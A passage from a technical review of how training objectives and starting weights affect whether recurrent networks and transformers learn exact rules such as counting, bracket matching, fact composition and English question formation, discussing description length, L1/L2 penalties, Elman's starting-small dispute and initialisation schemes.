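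For n from 1 to 1,500, the network made correct predictions at 77.3% of the steps where the rule allows only one next symbol, which run from the second b to the end marker. The share of whole strings it got right could be much lower, about 5% if it failed on every string beyond n = 72, as a drifting counter would.

### Scoring both networks

Training minimises the average cross-entropy per symbol, often plus a penalty multiplied by a coefficient λ. The L1 penalty is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and the L2 penalty is the sum of their squares. Description length instead adds the bits needed to encode the weights to the bits needed to encode the whole training set.

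Lan and colleagues count the bits in a weight by writing it as a fraction. Each integer becomes a row of 1s as long as its binary form, then a 0, then the binary form. So 2 becomes 11010 and 5 becomes 1110101, and with one bit for the sign, 2/5 takes 1 + 5 + 7 = 13 bits. A weight of 0.401 is almost the same size, but it is written as 401/1000, which takes 1 + 19 + 21 = 41 bits. A weight of 127 takes only 19 bits, although its L1 penalty is more than 300 times that of 0.401.

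The table gives the lowest score the researchers found near each network. The last column is calculated for a network whose weights are all zero, which gives each of the three symbols a probability of 1/3.

| Objective (lower is better) | Hand-built | Best trained | All weights zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.358 | 0.358 | 1.10 |
| Cross-entropy + 0.1 × L1 | 250 | 16.7 | 1.10 |
| Cross-entropy + 0.1 × L2 | 37,200 | 42.3 | 1.10 |
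| Description length, in bits | 3,920 | 5,880 | about 9,000 |

The correct network and the trained one have the same cross-entropy to three digits. Both penalties strongly favour the trained network, while description length favours the correct one. Lan and colleagues infer that a longer search, more training or more data would not have helped.

### How far the objective is to blame

With unlimited data, cross-entropy favours the correct network. The average loss is then

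H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

where p stands for the true probabilities and q for the network's. H(p) is the unavoidable uncertainty, and the divergence KL is zero only when q equals p. A network can therefore beat the true probabilities only on a finite sample. That happened here. The best run without a penalty or early stopping reached a loss of 0.357 on the training sample, slightly below the correct network's, and its test accuracy was only 65%.

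More strings from the same grammar would reduce this overfitting. Lan and colleagues are right that extra strings would not fix the counting error, since only about one string in 200 billion has an n of 73 or more. But a training set with many long strings would penalise the error, so it is partly due to the training data.

The penalties in this experiment were also very large. Going from blind guessing to perfect prediction saves 0.74 nats per symbol. At λ = 0.1, the smallest value in the search, an L1 penalty cancels that gain once the absolute values of the weights add up to 7.4. They add up to about 2,500 in the hand-built network and about 160 in the trained one, so both have a higher penalized loss than a network that has learned nothing. The L1 coefficient would have to be below about 0.0003 for the hand-built network to have the lower loss. All but 480 of the 3,360 runs used such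 penalties, so only those 480 could reasonably have been expected to find a counter.

The choice of 127 also inflates the hand-built network's penalties. In 32-bit arithmetic a sigmoid already rounds to 1 at an input of about 17. Replacing 127 with 17 throughout, and 254 with 34, would cut the L1 penalty to about a sixth and the L2 penalty to about a fiftieth, though both would still be higher than the trained network's. Not every gate in a counter needs to saturate, so a design with smaller weights might reduce the penalties further. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that a network with perfect performance may exist at a better point of the penalised objectives, though they think it unlikely.

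A penalty can also be expected to spoil this kind of counter for a more general reason. Suppose the forget gate has a constant input b. Its leak is about e⁻ᵇ, so the benefit of raising b shrinks exponentially as b grows. The L1 penalty pulls b down with a constant force, and the L2 penalty with a force that grows with b. Training therefore stops where some leak remains, however small λ is, so the counter fails at some length. This fits the earlier observation by El-Naggar and colleagues that trained LSTMs rarely have saturated units. Without a penalty, nothing pulls b down, but the upward force becomes so weak that training may effectively stop.

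Lan and colleagues also looked for better networks near the hand-built one. They chose two random directions in the space of weights and computed each objective on a grid of 51 × 51 points in the plane spanned by those directions. With L1 or L2, some points scored better than the correct network. One such point is enough to prove that the correct network is not a minimum, even though the plane covers only two of 108 dimensions.

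With description length, the correct network had the best score in the plane, but almost any network whose weights take few bits to encode would pass this test. A random step turns 127 into a number like 126.873 and a zero into a long fraction, so the number of bits needed to encode the weights rises steeply in every direction. A network with all its weights set to zero would probably appear to be a local minimum too.

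The direct comparison of 3,920 bits for the hand-built network with 5,880 for the trained one is better evidence, although it puts the trained network at a disadvantage. The trained network's weights came straight from gradient descent, and the researchers rounded them only to fractions with denominators up to 1,000. Replacing 401/1000 with 2/5 saves 28 bits, and saving an average of about 18 bits on each of the 108 numbers would eliminate the difference. It is not known whether the network would still count to 72 after such rounding.

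### Counting with a single ReLU unit

El-Naggar, Ryzhikov and colleagues (2023), in *Formal and Empirical Studies of Counting Behaviour in ReLU RNNs*, studied a network small enough to allow a proof of exactly which weights count. Its one hidden unit h reads brackets:

after an opening bracket: h ← max(0, a + Uh)

after a closing bracket: h ← max(0, b + Uh)

Since h cannot be negative, the researchers require only that it be zero whenever every opening bracket so far has been matched by a later closing bracket, even if there are extra closing brackets. The unit meets this requirement for all strings if and only if a > 0, b = −a and U = 1.

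To see why, take n opening brackets followed by n closing ones. The unit must stay above zero through n − 1 closing brackets and reach zero after the nth. If U is above 1, the stored value grows too fast for the closing brackets to bring it back to zero when n is large. If U is below 1, the value decays and reaches zero too soon. With U = 1, the value after n − 1 closing brackets is na + (n − 1)b, which is positive for every n only if a + b is at least 0. But a + b must also be at most 0 for the unit to reach zero after a single matched pair, so a + b must be 0.

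The researchers then varied U by up to 0.0005 and a by up to 0.02 around the correct values and measured the loss on strings of up to 50 symbols. They used sigmoid output units, with either squared error or binary cross-entropy as the loss. On strings of 1,000 symbols, the network with the correct weights went longest without a mistake, but neither loss was lowest at those weights. Training also moved networks away from correct starting weights. With squared error, ten networks that started from correct weights made their first mistake at symbol 905 on average. Only 12 of 35 runs from random weights learned the task, and those 12 made their first mistake at symbol 846 on average.

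The sigmoid outputs probably explain much of this. One output has the target 1 while a bracket is open and 0 otherwise. If its value is σ(h − 0.5), an exact counter outputs only 0.62 when one bracket is open. Making the steps up slightly larger than the steps down raises h and brings the output closer to 1. This increases the error at balanced positions, but they make up only about 5% of the data. In the trained networks, U and the ratio of a to b did tend to be too high.

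An exact counter can avoid this penalty with larger output weights. The output σ(20h − 10) is 0.99995 with one open bracket and 0.00005 with none, and the loss approaches zero as these weights grow further. The measured mismatch therefore depends on the output layer having modest, fixed weights. With large weights, exact counting would no longer raise the loss, but a counter that is off by 0.1% would do almost as well on strings of 50 symbols.

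El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2023), in *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences*, proved the corresponding conditions for a single linear unit, and standard training generally doesn't meet those conditions either.

### Evolving networks with short descriptions

Gradient descent cannot minimise description length, because the bit count jumps when a weight moves from 0.4 to 0.401 and has no useful slope. *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (Lan and colleagues) instead uses a genetic algorithm with 250 populations of 500 networks each. At every step, the algorithm picks two networks from a population and replaces the one with the greater description length with a mutated copy of the other. A mutation can change a weight or an activation function, or add or remove a unit or connection.

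For aⁿbⁿ, the search used 500 training strings and found a network with one hidden unit. The unit adds 2 for every a and subtracts 1 at every symbol, so its value rises by 1 on an a and falls by 1 on a b. During the a's, the output for a is 7/3 and the output for b is 1. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of exactly 0.7 and 0.3. These networks set negative outputs to zero before dividing, so they can give a symbol a probability of exactly zero, which a softmax cannot do.

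The network can be proved correct by tracking its values as it reads the string. The hidden unit holds k after the k-th a and n − k after the k-th b. Within each phase the outputs are the same for every k, so checking a few cases covers all strings. The error in the probabilities is below one in a million. The researchers gave similar proofs for aⁿbⁿcⁿ, aⁿb²ⁿ, aⁿbᵐcⁿ⁺ᵐ and binary addition.

Their proof for nested brackets of one kind covers less. It shows that the network never predicts a closing bracket when no bracket is open, or the end of the string when one is still open. The true probability of a new opening bracket is 0.3 at any depth, but the network's estimate falls from 0.33 with one open bracket to 0.11 with ten. The network follows the rule about which symbols are legal but only approximates their probabilities.

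To separate the effect of the objective from that of the search, Lan and colleagues ran the same algorithm on aⁿbⁿ with other objectives.

| Objective | Hidden units | Connections | Loss on longer strings, bits per symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to the data only | 126 | 299 | infinite |
| Fit + L1 | 6 | 23 | 0.553 |
| Fit + L2 | 6 | 33 | infinite |
| Description length | 1 | 7 | 0.258 (the optimum) |

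The infinite losses come from networks that gave probability 0 to a symbol that then appeared. These results are stronger evidence than the plots around the hand-built LSTM, because only the objective changed and each search could cover networks outside that region, but they come from just one language.

The search was unreliable even with the right objective. On a sample of 100 strings of aⁿbⁿcⁿ, the algorithm settled on an imperfect network, although the correct one it had found with 500 strings would have scored better. It also never learned nested brackets of two kinds perfectly. The researchers had built a network with a working stack by hand, and on 20,000 strings its total was 147,804 bits, lower than the 148,497 bits of the best evolved network. They suspect that a partial stack is useless, and that small improvements therefore lead the search away from a complete one.

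### When a short description favours the wrong network

Abudy and colleagues put a correct network into the starting population, so the search only had to keep it. They trained the networks on 500 strings per language, including nested sums and a small fragment of English with relative clauses. This table gives the final networks' excess loss on test strings, as a percentage of the optimum.

| Language | Description length | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
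|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 13.0 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| Brackets, one kind | 0.1 | 7.5 | 10.7 | 15.1 |
| Brackets, two kinds | 2.0 | 16.1 | 21.3 | 12.5 |
| Nested sums | −0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| English fragment | 2.0 | 12.6 | 21.0 | 39.4 |

Description length did at least as well as the other objectives on every language. Many of the larger figures depend on the large finite loss that the researchers substituted for an infinite one when a network gave probability 0 to a correct symbol. With the connections held fixed, all four objectives stayed within 0.2% of the optimum on aⁿbⁿ, but they still differed clearly on two kinds of bracket, on nested sums and on English.

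The paper's claim that description length selects perfect solutions over approximations is too strong. With two kinds of bracket, the hand-built stack needed 579 bits for the network and 2,122 for the data. The search replaced it with a worse solution that had a lower total, with 327 bits for the network and 2,130 for the data. In the English fragment, the search also replaced the correct network with a smaller one that ruled out a possible word.

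The smaller bracket network has the better description-length score only when the sample is small. Its own description is 252 bits shorter than the correct stack's, but it needs about 0.05 more bits to encode each test string, so the correct stack should score better from roughly 5,000 strings on. This agrees with the earlier experiment, in which the hand-built stack scored better on 20,000 strings.

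Abudy and colleagues also started with correct networks and trained them by gradient descent for 1,000 epochs. On aⁿbⁿ the excess loss rose from 0.1% to between 0.2% and 0.5%. On strings with one kind of bracket it rose from 0.8% to 1.0% without a penalty and to 4.4% or more with one. But the learning rate was very low. In the aⁿbⁿ run with the L1 penalty, the sum of the weights' absolute values fell only from 56.9 to 56.2. Because the weights barely changed, the experiment shows which way training pushes a correct network but not where it would end up. The test also weights strings by their probability, so getting worse at long counts hardly affects the result.

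### Versions that gradient descent can use

The case against L1 and L2 rests partly on the idea that one small weight with many digits can hold a great deal of information. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, shows that fixed precision removes this loophole. The theorem concerns networks that apply the same layer repeatedly and have unlimited memory. Every weight must be a multiple of some step δ, up to a fixed maximum. For a function f whose shortest program has K bits,

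smallest possible Σ|w|ᵖ / δᵖ ≈ K / log₂ K

and the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K grows. Here p = 1 gives the L1 penalty and p = 2 the L2 penalty. Every non-zero weight adds at least 1 to the left side, so a small total means few non-zero weights, and listing their positions and values gives a short program. In the other direction, Musat packs a program into the pattern of which weights are non-zero. A program of a million bits would need about 50,000 weights of the smallest size, if the formula is already accurate at that length.

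An ordinary penalty such as L1 or L2 can therefore measure simplicity, at least for complicated functions. But the program for aⁿbⁿ is tiny, so the theorem does not guarantee that either penalty would favour a counter over an approximation. The theorem also applies only to the best possible network, which training may not reach.

Other researchers have looked for description lengths that gradient descent can minimise. Lan and colleagues trace the idea back to 1993, when Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp minimised the encoding length of a network's weights together with its error. Some of these methods count only the bits needed to store each weight at the precision it requires. A weight that holds a gate open can change a good deal without any effect, so this encoding might suit an LSTM counter better than L1 or L2 does. Lan and colleagues suspect that the existing methods still allow small,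 highly specific weights.

Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, constructed a differentiable description length for transformers. It encodes weights using a mixture of bell curves that adapts during training, so weights that cluster around a few values take fewer bits. They proved that, as the transformer's size limits grow, minimising such an objective compresses any data set as well as the best possible two-part code, up to a constant. They then built a solution to an algorithmic task by hand, as Lan and colleagues had done for the LSTM. The new objective favoured this solution, which generalised well, but standard optimisers starting from random weights failed to find one like it.

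## Experiments that change the starting weights

When training misses a good solution, starting from different weights may allow it to find that solution. The best-known dispute about this concerns Elman's work on English-like sentences. He changed the starting weights indirectly, by training the network in stages. Each stage began with the weights from the stage before, so the network no longer had random weights when it began training on the hardest sentences.

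### Starting small

In *Incremental Learning, or The Importance of Starting Small*, Elman (1991) first reported the failure that led him to train in stages. The network made mistakes even on its training sentences. After "The boys who the girl", it might wrongly predict "chase" and then correctly predict "see" to agree with the distant "boys". We would not expect this pattern from a model that remembers only recent words.

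Staged sentences are a poor model of childhood, since children hear adult sentences from the beginning. Elman also tried extending the network's memory in stages instead. The network read the full language throughout, but in the first phase he reset its copied hidden state to 0.5 after every third or fourth word. The interval grew to four or five words, then five or six, then six or seven, and in the last phase he stopped the resets. The first phase needed 12 passes through the data instead of five, but the network ended up performing as well as the one trained on staged sentences.

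He attributed both successes to the network seeing only short stretches at first, which let it learn to distinguish nouns from verbs and singular from plural before it had to deal with nesting. In the successful network, one direction in the hidden space carried the number of the main subject through a relative clause, and another shifted with the depth of nesting. The failed network's hidden states were noisier and less clearly organised. According to a footnote, he got the same failure and the same success with several architectures, learning rates and ranges for the starting weights.

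### The full language from the start

Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, tried to replicate these results but found the opposite. They kept Elman's architecture and nearly the same grammar but added restrictions on meaning. In their language, for example, anyone can walk, but only humans can walk something else, which must be a dog. Of the six versions they made, version N had no such restrictions. In versions A to E, the restrictions applied within every clause, and they also applied between a relative clause and the noun it describes in 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of cases, respectively.

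For each version, 20 networks trained on the full language from the start, with relative clauses in 75% of the sentences. Another 20 trained first on simple sentences, then on corpora with 25% and 50% complex sentences, and finally on the full language. All 240 networks made 26 passes through corpora of 10,000 sentences.

Staging did not improve results in any of the six versions, and overall the networks that saw the full language from the start did clearly better. On new sentences, the average divergence between these networks' predictions and the true probabilities was 0.024 for version N, 0.068 for A and 0.092 for E, compared with 2.6 before training.

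These averages cover only the best 16 of the 20 networks in each condition, so they would not show it if up to four had got stuck. That matters because Elman claimed that the full language makes a network likely to get stuck. The 16 networks included are still enough to refute the stronger claim that such a network cannot learn the full language unless it starts small.

Neither side's networks had learned the grammar as a rule that holds at any depth of nesting. Rohde and Plaut's networks were almost perfect on sentences with one relative clause, quite good with two and much worse with three or four. Fewer than 5% of the sentences in the most complex corpora had more than nine words, so the networks had little training on deep nesting. The two sides therefore disagree about which kind of training gives the better approximation.

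Rohde and Plaut also give a reason to think that Elman's scores understate his network's performance. Elman's grammar did not supply exact probabilities, so he compared his network's predictions with probabilities estimated from sentences. Rohde and Plaut built a similar estimate from 250,000 sentences, and its cosine with the true probabilities was only 0.934, because many long sentences occur just once and the estimate overfits them. Their own networks scored 0.992 against the true probabilities but 0.929 against the estimate. Even a perfect network would probably have scored well below 1 on Elman's test, where his network scored 0.852.

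Their explanation is that recurrent networks start small without any help, learning correlations between neighbouring words first and then extending them one step at a time. In natural language, the words between a noun and its verb usually contain hints about the noun, since a relative clause about a dog tends to describe things that dogs do. The results only partly support this explanation. As it predicts, the advantage of the full language was larger in version E than in version A. But staging was especially harmful in version N, where relative clauses offer few such hints.

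Rohde and Plaut then looked for conditions under which staging would help. They removed every link between main and relative clauses, including number agreement, and tried final corpora in which every sentence was complex. The figures are divergences, so lower is better.

| Language | Full language from the start | Simple sentences first |
|---|---|---|
| Version A, all sentences complex | 0.078 | 0.081 |
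| Version E, all sentences complex | 0.112 | 0.120 |
| No links between clauses, 75% complex | 0.079 | 0.080 |
| No links between clauses, all complex | 0.105 | 0.064 |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. In that case, the network must remember the main noun across a stretch that gives no information about it, and no simple sentences show what the noun is needed for. They accept that staging may also be necessary in tasks like the one-unit experiment of Bengio and colleagues, where noise fills the gap between an event and the answer, but they consider such tasks unrepresentative of language.

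Rohde and Plaut did not report tests of limited memory in 1997. They thought it unlikely to help, partly because they understood Elman to have found it less effective than starting with simple sentences, although his papers report equally good final performance with both methods. Their 1999 paper, *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence*, covered both methods and concluded that neither simplified input nor limited memory is necessary, and that such restrictions hinder learning as the language becomes more like English.

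### Marcus's reply

Both sides were arguing about how children learn language. In 1967 E. Mark Gold proved that a learner who hears only correct sentences cannot be sure of identifying the right language if the candidates include all finite languages and at least one infinite one, because whatever the learner has heard so far also fits some finite language. Rohde and Plaut replied that sentences come with probabilities. If a learner keeps expecting a word that never occurs, its absence is evidence that the word doesn't belong there, which they call implicit negative evidence. A network with a softmax output uses this evidence automatically, because raising the probability of the word that did occur lowers the total probability of all the others.

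In a reply, Marcus (1999) agreed that these networks can sometimes use implicit negative evidence, but denied that this makes innate mechanisms for language unnecessary. The simulation covered a tiny fragment of simplified English, and nobody had compared it with data from children, so it did not show that the networks avoid children's errors or generalise as children do. He also objected that the networks do not represent syntax or meaning and do not distinguish in a principled way between rare and ungrammatical sentences.

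The last objection bears directly on whether the networks had learned rules. In one comparison, Rohde and Plaut report that the networks gave a total probability of 21% to 18 words that could not come next, or about 1.2% each. A legal word with a true probability of 0.5% could easily rank below those words. The 21% total is respectable for an approximation, since untrained networks give about 71% to illegal words, but no threshold on these outputs would separate rare legal words from illegal ones.

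Marcus is right about these networks, but not every network that learns from prediction has this problem. Lan and colleagues' hand-built and evolved networks give impossible symbols a probability at or very near zero. How well a network separates rare words from impossible ones depends largely on how accurately its hidden state tracks the position in the sentence.

### Did Elman's starting weights cause the failure?

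The two groups used different training settings, and the range of the starting weights differed by a factor of 1,000.

| | Elman | Rohde and Plaut |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | between −0.001 and 0.001 | between −1 and 1 |
| Learning rate | 0.1, later 0.06 | 0.004, later 0.0003 |
| Momentum | none | 0.9 |
| Output units | sigmoid | softmax |
| Error measure | squared error | divergence |

Momentum adds a fraction of the previous weight change to each new one. On a steady slope, a momentum of 0.9 eventually makes steps ten times as large as they would be without it, so the effective learning rates were 0.1 and 0.04, much closer to each other than the rates listed in the table.

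Rohde and Plaut repeated the comparison with settings like Elman's, on a version of language N adjusted to match his. The squared error was 0.088 for networks that trained on the full language from the start and 0.107 for those that began with simple sentences. With Rohde and Plaut's own settings, the error was 0.0042. They therefore reproduced poor learning on the full language, but starting with simple sentences made it worse. Because they changed all five settings at once, the comparison doesn't show how much of the twentyfold difference came from the starting weights.

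We can calculate how the narrow range affects the network before training. A word passes through a layer of 10 units, the 70 hidden units, and another layer of 10 units before it reaches the output. Weights drawn uniformly from −r to r have a standard deviation of r/√3. A 70 × 70 matrix of these weights therefore multiplies the length of a typical vector by about √70 × r/√3, or 4.8r. The logistic function then multiplies differences by its slope, which is at most 1/4. With r = 1, many units are away from the steepest point, so the slope averages roughly 0.15.

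| Before training | r = 0.001 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical difference in a hidden unit between two words just read | about 0.0000001 | about 0.05 |
| Share of a difference that survives the next word | about 0.1% | about 70% |

With the narrow range of starting weights, the hidden state is nearly the same after every word, so it retains almost nothing about the previous word. This is an extreme form of the Markovian bias of small weights. The error signal also passes back through these tiny weights, so at first the network can learn little except each word's overall frequency.

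A chain of four weights, one for each layer between a word and the prediction, shows how long this can last. Suppose all four weights have the same value u and their product should become 1. With the squared error ½(1 − u⁴)², gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to

(1 − u⁴) u³

With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights take about 480 steps to reach 0.5 if they start at 0.1, 50,000 steps if they start at 0.01, and 5 million if they start at 0.001. A real layer has many parallel paths and takes fewer steps, but the delay has the same cause. The point where all weights are zero is a saddle, and a network that starts very close to it leaves very slowly.

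This may well explain Rohde and Plaut's poor results with the narrow range, but it fits Elman's original failure less well. His network sometimes got agreement right across several relative clauses, so it must have left the flat region. He also reported the same failure with other weight ranges. The safest conclusion is that the architecture was not at fault, since networks of the same design learned a very similar language under different training settings.

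### Starting weights that preserve the past

Researchers have designed other starting schemes so that the network keeps its past from the first step. In 2015 Quoc Le, Navdeep Jaitly and Geoffrey Hinton proposed starting a ReLU network with the identity matrix as its recurrent table U (1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere) and zeros as its constants. While the units stay positive, the update is simply

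hₜ = hₜ₋₁ + W xₜ

so each unit starts as a running total of its inputs. Differences between hidden states survive unchanged, and so does the gradient, because every factor in the long product of backpropagation through time is 1. On four benchmarks, two of them artificial tasks with long gaps, the network performed about as well as an LSTM.

These starting weights are close to a solution for counting. Each unit already has the feedback weight of exactly 1 that El-Naggar and colleagues' bracket counter needs, so training only has to make the steps up and down equal in size. However, training can also move the feedback weight away from 1.

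Starting from the identity matrix helps less with parity, because the network still has to turn a running total of the 1s into an answer that alternates each time the total increases. The identity start may even be a disadvantage. Van Rossem and Saxe's condition for merging states, N / Gᵐ > K, is easiest to meet when G is small, but the identity matrix makes G about 1, where G is the factor by which each symbol multiplies distances. This prediction assumes that their formula still holds so far from the small weights they studied.

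In an LSTM, the constant in the forget gate has a similar effect. If all weights and constants start near zero, the gate has the value σ(0) = 0.5, and the memory cell loses half its content at every step. Felix Gers and colleagues, who introduced the forget gate, started it with a positive constant so that it would be mostly open. In 2015 Rafal Jozefowicz and colleagues found that a constant of 1 was enough to close the gap between LSTMs and GRUs in their comparison. We can compute how much of a stored value remains at the start of training:

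| Constant in the forget gate | Gate value | Left after 20 steps | Left after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.0001% | practically nothing |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.2% | practically nothing |
| 3 | 0.95 | 38% | 0.8% |
| 4.6 | 0.99 | 82% | 37% |

A constant of 1 multiplies what remains after 20 steps by about 2,000, but the cell is still far from holding a value over 100 steps. Training must open the gate further, and the larger starting gradient makes this easier.

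Corentin Tallec and Yann Ollivier derived a rule for choosing the constant in 2018. They asked what a network needs if the same sequence may arrive faster or slower. Consider a unit that moves a fraction α of the way towards a new value at each step:

hₜ = (1 − α) hₜ₋₁ + α gₜ

If the sequence runs at half speed, α must be roughly halved to give the same behaviour. If the speed varies along the sequence, α has to depend on the input, which makes it a gate. A unit with a fixed α remembers for about 1/α steps. An LSTM cell therefore starts with a memory of about T steps if its forget gate is set to 1 − 1/T and its input gate to 1/T, which requires biases of ln(T − 1) and −ln(T − 1). Tallec and Ollivier drew a different T for each cell, up to the longest gap expected in the data, so that the network starts with a range of memory spans.

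For T = 100, the constant is ln 99 ≈ 4.6, the last row of the table. For T = 1,000, the gate is 0.999. A cell with that gate value would hold a single event over several hundred steps, but it would leak too much to count deeply nested brackets well. Exact counting requires the gate to move the rest of the way to 1.

Good results on tasks with long gaps are weak evidence for any starting scheme, because random guessing can solve some of these tasks. Bengio (1999) and his co-authors drew random weights, tested the network without training it, and drew again if it failed. On several widely used benchmarks this was faster than more complex methods, because solutions are common in the space of weights. If one random network in 1,000 solves a task, 1,000 guesses have about a 63% chance of finding a solution, and any scheme that moves the starting weights slightly in the right direction will look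 impressive. Guessing would practically never find an exact counter, since its weights have to satisfy exact equations.

### A looped transformer that starts as the identity

The same idea also appears in transformers that apply their layers repeatedly. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained models in which a block of layers processes the whole input R times with the same weights. These models are recurrent in depth, meaning that the hidden state passes from one round to the next while the input stays the same.

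Each part of the block adds its output to the state it receives:

h ← h + P·F(h)

Here F is the attention or feed-forward computation, and P is the last weight matrix applied to its result. The researchers set P to zero before training. The block then returns its input unchanged however often it runs, and the gradient passes back through any number of rounds without shrinking or growing. Learning can still begin at once because the other weights are random and F(h) is not zero, so the error has a nonzero gradient with respect to P.

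The task was to combine facts. Given "the performer of Imagine" and "the spouse of", for example, the model has to identify John Lennon internally and then answer Yoko Ono. The facts came from an artificial network of 2,000 entities and 200 relations. During training, the model saw all 40,000 single facts and about 274,000 combinations of two, but 5% of the single facts never appeared in any combination. Questions that combine two of these facts test whether the model has learned to look up one fact after the other, because it cannot have memorised those combinations.

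With R = 1, an ordinary four-layer transformer, the model failed completely on these questions. With R = 2 it began to succeed, but it needed about 7,000 passes through the data, compared with about 2,000 for R = 4. Kohli and colleagues found that the R = 4 model learned in three stages. It fitted the training combinations after roughly 100 passes. Much later, it solved new combinations of facts it had already seen combined. It began to combine the remaining 5% only when it was nearly perfect on those.

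They explain the difference by where a model stores its facts. An ordinary transformer looks up the first fact in its lower layers and the second in its upper ones. Training does not push it to store a fact in the upper layers if that fact never comes second in a training example. A looped model uses the same layers for both steps, so a fact stored once is available for either. The models with R = 1 and R = 2 used the same starting scheme, so the starting weights do not account for this difference. Their role was to keep training stable over many rounds.

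Kohli and colleagues also trained their model in stages to teach it longer chains of facts, because earlier work suggested that such tasks generally require an easy-to-hard order. They began with single facts and chains of two, added chains of three only when accuracy on new chains of two reached 95%, and continued in this way for longer chains. Unlike Elman, who discarded the sentences of each stage before moving to the next, they kept all the earlier facts in the training set to prevent forgetting. The chains also fit the exception in the starting-small dispute, because the relations in a chain of five give few hints about the entities between them, so a model that cannot yet do two steps has little to build on.

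### Large weights and memorisation

Starting weights can also be too large. In *Back Propagation is Sensitive to Initial Conditions*, Kolen and Pollack (1990) used one of the smallest networks that can compute exclusive-or, with two inputs, two hidden units and one output. They tested 114 combinations of learning rate, momentum and range of starting weights, and counted how many networks gave the right answers within 50,000 passes through the four examples. As the range grew from ±2 to ±4, the failure rate rose from 5% to 50%. Kolen and Pollack did not think that slow learning on the flat ends of the logistic function could explain failures in the middle of the range, so they mapped which starting points succeed on two-dimensional slices of the weight space. They describe the outcome as sensitive to initial conditions.

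Those networks failed to fit their four examples. Larger networks can fit their data, but large starting weights can make them generalise badly. Theorists distinguish lazy learning, in which the hidden layer barely changes, from rich learning, in which training changes it substantially.

A linear network with 100 hidden units shows the difference between large and small starting weights. Its output is the sum of 100 products uᵢvᵢ, where uᵢ is the weight into a unit and vᵢ the weight out of it. If all weights start at size 1 with random signs and training has to raise the output by 1, changing every weight by 0.005 in the right direction is enough, so training leaves the hidden layer almost unchanged. If the weights start at size 0.01, the products add up to almost nothing. To reach an output of 1 with every product contributing equally, the weights have to grow to about 0.1, ten times their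 starting size, so the final hidden layer is mostly a result of training.

A lazy network fits its data by combining the random features it started with. If it has enough of them, it can fit each training example separately without learning what the examples have in common. Van Rossem and Saxe's parity networks did this when their starting weights were too large.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, found a similar division in transformers. They trained models on tasks that combined simple operations, then tested them on combinations absent from training. Models with small starting weights learned each operation separately and could apply them in new combinations, while models with large starting weights memorised the mappings in the training data. The researchers suspect that small starting weights favour solutions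 of low complexity, and that learning each operation separately is the simpler solution. If so, small starting weights would have part of the effect of a description-length objective, which favours simple solutions explicitly.

They control the scale with a number γ. The starting weights of a layer with d inputs have standard deviation

1/d^γ

At γ = 0.5, the layer roughly preserves the size of its input. A larger γ makes the starting weights smaller. With 400 inputs, their standard deviation is 0.05 at γ = 0.5 and about 0.008 at γ = 0.8.

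### Why small weights can help or hinder

The transformer results seem to conflict with those from the dispute over starting small. Small starting weights helped transformers find the general solution, but the recurrent language networks did far better with the settings that included large ones. Converting the recurrent networks' starting weights to the scale used for the transformers shows how much the starting weights differed between these experiments.

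| Recurrent weights | Inputs to each unit | Standard deviation | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rohde and Plaut | 70 | 0.58 | 0.1 |
| A table that roughly preserves size | d | 1/√d | 0.5 |
| van Rossem and Saxe, parity | 100 | about 0.01 | about 1 |
| Elman | 70 | 0.0006 | 1.8 |

Elman's weights were about 17 times smaller than those that led to a general solution for parity. The effect of small weights also depends on the architecture. In a transformer, each layer adds its result to the state it receives, so a layer with tiny weights passes the input on almost unchanged. A simple recurrent network replaces its state at each step, so tiny weights make the new state nearly constant whatever the input. The zero-start scheme of Kohli and colleagues sets only the last weight matrix in each part to zero, so training can begin immediately. In Elman's network, all the matrices had tiny weights, and the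 error signal had to pass through several of them.

The experiments also measured different things. Zhang and colleagues, like van Rossem and Saxe, compared the solutions found by networks that had fitted their training data. Rohde and Plaut compared how closely networks approximated the probabilities after a fixed 26 passes. Small starting weights slow early training, which puts networks that have them at a disadvantage when the number of passes is fixed. Any benefit for generalisation may appear only much later, as it did for new combinations in the looped transformers.

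Memorisation was also much less of a danger in the language experiments. The parity training set was small enough for a network to store every string separately. Rohde and Plaut trained a network with 6,936 weights on 10,000 varied sentences, which they considered impossible for it to memorise. Large starting weights could therefore speed up learning without giving the network an easy way to store its examples. A network with a more general solution, one that handled deeper nesting, would also have gained very little on Rohde and Plaut's tests, because they discarded every sentence longer than 16 words and drew the test sentences from the same distribution as the final training corpus.

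## Training many copies of one network from different seeds

Even when the range of the starting weights is fixed, each seed gives a network different weights within that range and usually a different order of training examples. Researchers can measure how much the seed matters by training many copies of one network and counting how many learn the rule. The results are easiest to interpret when the training data fit two rules equally well, because new sentences can then show which rule each copy learned.

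### Two rules for forming a question

English turns "The newt will sleep" into "Will the newt sleep?" by moving an auxiliary verb (such as "will", "can" or "does") to the front. The correct rule is to move the main verb's auxiliary, which depends on the structure of the sentence. A simpler rule is to move whichever auxiliary comes first. Both rules give the right question for "The newt will amuse the yak that can swim", but a relative clause after the subject separates them:

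| | |
|---|---|
| Statement | The newt that can swim will sleep. |
| Moving the main verb's auxiliary | Will the newt that can swim sleep? |
| Moving the first auxiliary | Can the newt that swim will sleep? |

Chomsky argued that children hardly ever hear such questions yet always learn the correct rule, so they must have an innate constraint that rules out the simpler one. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018), in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, tested whether recurrent networks, which have no such constraint, could learn the correct rule from similar data.

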